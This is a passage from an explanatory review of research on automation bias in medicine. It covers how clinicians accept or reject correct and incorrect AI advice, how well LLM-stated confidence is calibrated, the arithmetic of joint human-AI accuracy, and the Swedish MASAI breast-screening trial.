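Dratsch and colleagues mainly studied commission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also studied omission errors. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same images with commercial AI software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the images so that the software missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

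Of the 14 cancers the software missed, a typical reader found ten when working alone but only five or six when using the software, a drop in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The absence of a mark had apparently reassured the readers.

Surprisingly, on the 14 healthy images with a misleading mark, the readers gave fewer false alarms with the software than without it, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall when working alone. Only two did so with the software, which had marked three places on the image. The software had given those places suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

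Both changes mean that the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Since everyone read without AI first, sensitivity could have fallen partly because the readers became more cautious about recalls in general. That is probably not the full explanation, because eye-tracking data in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong. On the missed cancers, they fixated on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they found almost half as many cancers. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

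The researchers urged software makers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. They warned against doing this by simply adding marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for images without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although images with many marks may also be harder to read.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how mistakes in an LLM's advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output critically.

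Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

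The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors in the advice. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, scores in them fell by roughly 28 points.

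The trial that found the 14-point drop compared physicians given flawed LLM advice with physicians given error-free advice. It had no unassisted group, so it cannot show whether physicians do better or worse with an LLM than without one. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a seminar on the research, wrongly describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians. A separate trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without an LLM.

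The trial does not measure whether the training helped either, because all the physicians had taken the course. It shows only that they could still be misled after 20 hours of training. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further remedy on 72 physicians with similar training.

### Is it the machine or the mistake?

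In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information ordinarily causes a drop like this. If they are right, a physician who got the same mistake from a textbook or a colleague would have been misled just as much. "Automation bias" would then be a misleading name for a general weakness in how people take advice.

An earlier experiment comes close to testing this. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones.

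Both groups of doctors diagnosed far more accurately with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI or a human made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer in quality but still followed it, which supports the distinction between trust and reliance. Their lower rating may depend on the setting, because physicians in a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, rated AI advice higher than human advice.

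Individual results varied widely around the average. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Each participant received only two wrong suggestions, so some will have landed in these groups by luck, and the figures don't prove that there are two stable types of doctor.

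On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are largely right about commission errors. Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians accept wrong answers from an LLM, but they had no third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name, so they could not show that an LLM misleads more than another source would. Gaube and colleagues made such a comparison and found no clear difference, although with two wrong suggestions per doctor they could not rule out a small one.

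A patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off because a colleague's advice could have led the doctor to the same mistake. Automated advice also reaches doctors differently. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may show its answer on every case, before the doctor has formed a view. Even if a wrong answer from software is no more persuasive than one from a person, doctors may see many more wrong answers from software.

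The experiment also used identical wording under both labels, so it did not test whether an LLM's fluent style makes its errors more convincing than a colleague's hesitant remark. Sánchez considers that plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. As for omission errors, a colleague who looked at a scan first and mentioned nothing might reduce a radiologist's attention as much as software that draws no box, but Taib and colleagues did not compare the two.

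### Errors the researchers did not plant

Some researchers have used real errors made by working software. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with a model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of genetic test.

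In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the model's side of that line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Earlier studies it cites found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

This 7% is not comparable with the figures from the mammography experiments. It is a share of all estimates, including those where nobody could have been misled because the model was right or the expert was already wrong. Experts who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the model must have given way more than 7% of the time. However, some of the 38 new mistakes might have happened even without the model. Pathologists often give a different estimate when they see the same image again, and no group repeated the task without the model.

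The same experiment measured anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their own estimates toward a number they have seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the software's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. The software made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but its poor figures still influenced them, though less strongly. An expert who estimates 20% and sees a wrong figure of 40% may settle on 29%, which is closer to her own estimate but on the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

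Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to distinguish doctors following an automated suggestion from doctors reaching the same diagnosis on their own. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An LLM-based assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in all of them. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

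When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' own first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. A doctor and an LLM can independently reach the same wrong diagnosis because the symptoms point to it. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 57% would have looked like overreliance. Taken at face value, the difference between the two groups means that seeing the suggestion accounted for less than a third of the 57%. The study was too small to confirm even that effect, since the adjusted difference was 17 points with a confidence interval from −3 to 37. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

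*AISIM*, a study of radiologists and general practitioners, made a similar comparison and found a clear effect. If the software's top three suggestions were all wrong, participants had 3.8 times the odds of agreeing with it when they used it. For example, a doctor who would make the same error as the software in 20% of such cases unaided would make it in about 49% with the software. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 8.8, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

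### What makes wrong answers harder to reject

Experience seems to help, though not reliably. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the field moved less towards the model's figure. But the breast-screening readers who overlooked the unmarked cancers were highly experienced, and *AISIM* found no significant effect of experience.

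Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Ten of them measured how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. In five, experts agreed with the advice less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Experts who agree less often may also reject correct advice, and only two studies in the review found specifically that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

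Workload is harder to study because researchers have to imitate it. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The experts made 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates with the countdown and the same number without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it, but with so few harmful switches this difference is suggestive at most. Across all the images, the experts also moved further towards the model's figure under the countdown. A countdown is unlike the end of a long shift, when a pathologist may be tired but can still decide to spend another minute on a difficult slide.

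How hard an answer is to check probably matters as much. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Radiologists often overlook problems in these places, and a doctor who did not know to look there would have found nothing to contradict the advice. On an easier X-ray, most doctors got the diagnosis right whatever the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research that found that users generally defer more to automated answers that are harder to verify independently.

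Sánchez suggests that this could explain why software helps more with some tasks than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If it is right, missed findings would also be among the hardest errors to catch, because a clinician checking an unmarked image has to search all of it.

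### From the laboratory to the clinic

The harm that wrong answers do in practice depends on how often the software is wrong and how often a wrong answer changes a judgement that would otherwise have been right. The experiments give some evidence about how often judgements change, but they cannot show how often software is wrong in practice, because the researchers usually set the error rate themselves. Wrong answers made up 30% of the test cases for Dratsch and colleagues, 47% for Taib and colleagues and 25% for Gaube and colleagues. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. These high error rates were reasonable, because with realistic ones the researchers would have needed thousands of cases to collect enough mistakes.

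In the Norwegian sample, software with a threshold of 8 missed about 11% of breast cancers. At the Swedish trial's rate of 795 cancers per 100,000 women, it would miss roughly 86, or one for every 1,200 women screened, compared with almost one image in four in the eye-tracking study. If the readers' drop in detection of such cancers from 71% to 39% carried over in full, they would overlook about 27 additional cancers per 100,000 women. This is a real harm, but far smaller than one would expect from the headline figure, and in the Swedish trial the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI outweighed any such losses.

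The drop might be smaller in a clinic, where radiologists may take more care with real patients and many screening programmes have a second reader. It might also be larger, because participants who see the software fail repeatedly in one sitting have good reason to become wary of it, while a radiologist who meets one missed cancer in 1,200 images has almost none. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the eye-tracking study, warned that even experienced colleagues who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. The readers in that study had little experience with AI, so their results don't show how such familiarity would affect radiologists. Clinics also can't count on doctors to learn from the software's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence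 that contradicted a wrong AI classification.

Researchers have rarely observed clinics directly. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI. A more recent trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that practising doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could distinguish clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot barely better than chance, which they took as strong evidence against wholesale copying. But this comparison would not detect a doctor who accepts one wrong suggestion in a hundred, and it cannot show which of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong.

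## Can users tell from confidence or experience that an answer is wrong?

A doctor who cannot check an answer directly can still look for signs that it is unreliable. The software may display a confidence level, the doctor may feel unsure herself, and over time she may learn whether earlier answers were correct.

### The software's stated confidence

An image classifier is trained to output a score, which developers can compare with biopsy results and rescale if it runs too high. When a user asks an LLM how sure it is, the model produces a figure such as "90%" by predicting likely text, as it does for the rest of its reply. This process doesn't ensure that the figure matches how often such answers are right.

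LLMs do have an internal counterpart to the classifier's score. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can see the probability it gave to the letter "B". *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared these probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 American exam questions. The probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o, one of the larger ones. They are harder to use when the model writes free text, because they then also depend on the choice of words.

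Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 older LLMs on 1,965 questions. The models' average stated confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Even GPT-4o, which had one of the widest gaps, averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. A doctor would have learned very little from these confidence figures about whether an answer was right. The weaker models also tended to state higher confidence than the stronger ones.

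Newer models do better on average. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six LLMs on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. They sorted each model's answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated the following:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

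Suppose a model gives 60% of its answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of those right, and gives the other 40% with 80% confidence and gets 70% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. In the test, GPT-5 answered 91.1% of the questions correctly with an error of 0.063, while GPT-4o answered 85.7% correctly with an error of 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. A model's overall error can also hide a weak specialty. Averaged across the models, the error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

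A model could also have a low calibration error without its confidence helping anyone find mistakes, because it could state its average accuracy on every question. The useful measure for finding mistakes is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test on questions about medical images, one model was right about 80% of the time but had 100% confidence in every answer, which gave it an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

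Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found a much better result, an AUC of 0.876 for a model that diagnosed 93.5% of constructed cases correctly. But the model's errors clustered in cases with conflicting evidence, where a doctor would most want a warning, and its confidence in those cases was higher than its accuracy justified. Nazzal also found that newer models were not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

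These were all test questions. In a working primary care clinic, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found no association between a model's confidence and its accuracy, although its confidence rose as the conversations went on. One likely cause of such overconfidence is training a model to follow instructions and to give answers people prefer. According to research that *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises, this training makes the model more accurate but also inflates its confidence.

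A hospital could use the model's stated confidence if it had tested the model on the kinds of cases it sees and found that confidence was clearly lower for wrong answers. Doctors could then check the answers below some cut-off, though they would still miss wrong answers with confidence above it.

### Why fluent wording tells the user little

People usually hesitate and hedge when they are unsure, so the way a colleague speaks gives a listener some idea of how sure they are. An LLM generates its explanation from the case and its own recommendation, whether or not that recommendation is correct. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, give the example of an explanation that links a change on a heart tracing to a heart attack. The explanation sounds just as authoritative if the patient actually has pericarditis, an inflammation around the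 heart that can cause the same change.

An expert may be able to spot the mistake in a wrong explanation. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, LLM explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Together with the 14-point drop among the physicians who received altered ChatGPT recommendations, this suggests that expertise protects doctors on some tasks but not others.

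References can mislead in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a test in which 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise. But those who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when a citation seemed to support it, compared with 92% otherwise. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

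### The user's own confidence

Doctors misjudge their accuracy even when they work without software. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, which involved no AI, medical students had the largest gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Users' doubt would still be a useful warning if it increased when the software was wrong.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. The results below come from Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial.

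| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| **Average confidence (3-point scale)** | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Confidence rose by about the same amount whether the explanation was right or wrong. Students who read misleading explanations were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, while those who read correct explanations were still somewhat surer of their right answers. Students who no longer feel unsure have less reason to ask for advice. Uncertainty normally prompts them to ask, as Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*.

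In the trial's misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with about 20% in the control group. Yet correct explanations barely changed the score, when they should have helped a great deal if students simply followed the software. The questions were also so hard for these students that, if each had five options, the control group's score was close to chance. The result is weak evidence about qualified doctors.

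Khanna and colleagues asked 257 medical students to divide 100 points among five possible treatments, look at a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divide the points again. The recommendations were right 73% of the time. The researchers measured confidence by squaring each treatment's share of the points and adding the squares. The result is 0.2 if a student spreads the points evenly and 1 if they all go to one treatment.

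Students were only slightly less confident when the software was wrong, and explanations narrowed the difference. Without explanations, their final confidence averaged 0.890 when the software was right and 0.840 when it was wrong. With explanations, the averages were 0.922 and 0.886. A confidence of 0.886 corresponds to putting about 94 points on one treatment and 6 on another. When the software was wrong and students saw explanations, they gave the correct treatment an average of only 9.4 points.

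Users may notice that the software has influenced them without knowing whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

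### Confidence among clinicians

Fewer studies have measured this in qualified clinicians, but the results are broadly similar. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of lesions they diagnosed correctly fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

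In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay on X-rays, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with AI. With AI, all three groups became more confident in both their right and wrong readings, but accuracy improved significantly only among the students. The difference in confidence between right and wrong readings shrank among the students and dentists and remained clearer among the radiologists.

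In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. Some of the change in confidence may have come from seeing the images a second time. No group reread the images without AI, so the software's share of the change is unknown.

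Confidence became a better guide to accuracy in one study, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), in which radiologists and a model each made assessments with and without the other's support. Support increased the average difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence judgements from about 16 to 33 percentage points. Without support, the model gave the maximum confidence, 10 out of 10, to all its errors.

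Users may rightly doubt an automated answer and still not make a better decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents received AI risk estimates that either matched or contradicted the breast images. Their median confidence was 4 in the matching estimates and 2 in the contradictory ones, so they evidently noticed a problem. Yet their management recommendations were correct 84.0% of the time with matching estimates and 67.3% with contradictory ones. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the less experienced residents could sense a bad estimate but did not know what to replace it with.

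A clinician's disagreement with the software is also a sign that the software may be wrong, but not a decisive one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the software's in 499 assessments. They accepted its answer in 395 of these and were then right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were usually wrong, with only 33 correct diagnoses. The software was therefore wrong in at least 32% of the cases where they rejected its answer, compared with about 4% of those where they accepted it.

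A user's confidence is probably most useful if she records it before she sees the automated answer, so that the answer cannot inflate it. Her confidence also has to match her accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely improved more with AI. A radiologist who knows which of her readings are shaky can defer to the AI on those and keep her own judgment on the rest. The finding is an association, and average accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points with AI. All of these measurements of users' confidence come from test cases, where a mistake could not harm a patient.

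### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* gave 223 physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, unusually good conditions for learning from experience that a system was wrong. They imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and found out immediately whether the patient recovered.

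Patients' labels made no difference to their recovery, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled "high sensitivity" | Labelled "low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
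|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: patients treated** | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1: effectiveness rating** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| **Experiment 2: patients treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2: effectiveness rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

After seeing 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the AI, the physicians in the first experiment rated its reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels more closely, so here too reliance did not depend on stated trust. The researchers did not ask about reliability in the second experiment.

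The physicians' own treatment choices helped hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of the others would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. The labels would therefore have seemed correct to a physician who compared overall recoveries. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

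The physicians can reasonably be defended, because they knew nothing about the disease and presumed the classification was valid. The researchers acknowledge that deferring to it could have been sensible. Sixty patients is also a small sample. In the first experiment, chance could easily have produced a 14-point difference in recovery between the treated patients in the two groups, so one physician's session could not rule out a modest real difference.

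The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and chance would rarely have produced a gap of more than 24 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates. The physicians still rated a useless drug as moderately effective, even for the "low sensitivity" group. They saw many patients recover after treatment and apparently gave too little weight to those who recovered without it.

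The AI label may not have caused the pattern. An earlier version of the experiment, which tested members of the public and described the labels without mentioning AI, produced the same pattern. No group of physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. The experiments show that people find it hard to unlearn a classification, whoever supplies it, in a hypothetical task with almost no clinical detail.

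Users may not learn to recognize errors even when they follow a pattern, which should make them easier to learn. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on all ten that had one particular mixture. Participants adopted its bias even though they could see the cells themselves.

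### Late and missing outcomes

Doctors rarely get feedback as fast or as complete as the physicians in these experiments did. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer because the software drew no box on the image, another hospital may find the cancer 18 months later. By then the radiologist has read thousands of other images, and the clinic may have updated the software. Even if told about the cancer, the radiologist may not remember what was on the screen.

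A decision can also prevent users from seeing the outcomes they would need to judge it. Suppose a physician in the first experiment had treated none of the "low sensitivity" patients. She would have seen 20% of them recover, which fits the label, and could never have learned that 70% would have recovered with the drug. Similarly, a fraud agency that investigates only flagged claims doesn't learn which of the other claims were fraudulent.

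When users don't learn the outcomes, they judge the software by whether it agrees with them. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study of doctors who used an AI tool for chest X-rays in practice, found that they gained confidence when its output matched their own readings or the radiologist's report. Agreement with their own readings cannot reveal a mistake that they and the software both make. The radiologist's report is a better check if the radiologist interpreted the X-ray without seeing the software's answer.

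Doctors who are asked to consider how reliable the software is still need to be told whether it is right in each case. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which physicians judged whether an AI's list of diagnoses was correct, but were not warned when they trusted it too much. They overestimated its accuracy by about 30%, and their own diagnoses were no better than those of physicians who did not make these judgments.

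Users could learn more from experience if the hospital also followed up patients the software had cleared and told staff the totals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists feedback on a system's performance among the factors that helped clinicians match their trust to its competence. However, only 11 of the studies reported such a match.

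## Does a person with AI decide better than the person or the AI alone?

A person working with software may be more accurate than either alone, less accurate than either, or somewhere in between. The result depends on how often each is right and on which of the software's answers the person accepts.

### The arithmetic of joint decisions

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The person accepts a share r1 of its right answers and a share r0 of its wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she judges the case herself and may still reach the same answer. Her own judgment is right with probability h1 if the AI was right and h0 if it was wrong.

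joint accuracy = a × [r1 + (1 − r1) × h1] + (1 − a) × (1 − r0) × h0

Suppose a hospital's software is right in 90% of cases. A doctor accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Her own judgement is right in 70% of the cases the software gets right and in 60% of those it gets wrong, which makes 69% overall. Out of 1,000 cases, the two of them produce these results:

| | She accepts the answer | She rejects it and decides correctly | She rejects it and decides wrongly |
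|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right (900 cases)** | 720 | 126 | 54 |
| **AI wrong (100 cases)** | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The joint decision is right in 876 cases, or 87.6%. That is much better than the doctor alone and slightly worse than the software alone. She rescued 30 cases that the software had got wrong, but she spoiled 54 that it had got right. A person improves on the software only if she rescues more cases than she spoils:

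(1 − a) × (1 − r0) × h0 > a × (1 − r1) × (1 − h1)

If the doctor accepted 95% of the AI's right answers instead of 80%, she would replace only 13 or 14 of them with wrong ones, and joint accuracy would rise to 91.7%, higher than the doctor or the AI achieves alone. If she still accepted 80% of the right answers but never accepted a wrong one, joint accuracy would be 90.6%. In this example, accepting more right answers prevents about 40 errors per 1,000 cases, while never accepting a wrong one prevents 30.

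Underreliance can therefore do as much harm as overreliance. A doctor may dismiss a tumour that the software marked, or a benefits officer may pay a false claim despite a correct flag. General scepticism doesn't solve the problem. If training made the doctor accept only 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, she would accept fewer mistakes, but joint accuracy would drop to 83.4%.

Doctors also sometimes rely too little on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented at the symposium. In the study, the AI model had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the radiologists giving its output too little weight.

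Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and an AI working together outperform either one alone. This is a stricter test than outperforming the unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies passed the easier test mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done better by always following it.

### Breast screening

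The strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, the usual practice in Europe. In the other group, software first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to examine the images before switching on the software's marks.

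The detection results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Gommers and colleagues later added the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after an all-clear and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
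| **Women screened** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Women recalled who had no cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. With AI, the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in this rate, which they did, but the trial did not establish that the rate fell.

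The extra detections are harder to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even allowing for chance, this suggests that many of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have grown until a later screening found them, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting them would be overdiagnosis.

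The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to stay harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, interprets the many small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit. However, among invasive cancers, grade I tumours, the least aggressive kind, increased the most, from 67 to 100. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on either is unknown.

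MASAI also did not test the software working alone, and the radiologists filtered its results heavily. The researchers told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. Even if every cancer in the group had received that score, only 11% of those women would have had cancer, compared with 30.5% of the women the radiologists recalled. A system designed to decide alone would use a higher threshold, so we can't tell from these figures how well it would perform.

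The researchers showed radiologists the scores to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". They hoped a high score would make radiologists look harder and a low score would make them less inclined to recall healthy women. The same influence leads people to accept wrong answers, but this software was accurate enough for it to help on average. Two earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, which used AI differently, found only 4% to 5% more cancers.

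The advantage also grew during the trial. Radiologists with AI found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to trust the software as follow-up tests confirmed its findings, which would be a rise in r1 in the formula. Chance could also explain the change.

All four screening sites used the same AI product and the same make of X-ray machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The result may not apply to clinics where these differ. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final analysis, said in a news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that the findings could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

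### Colonoscopy

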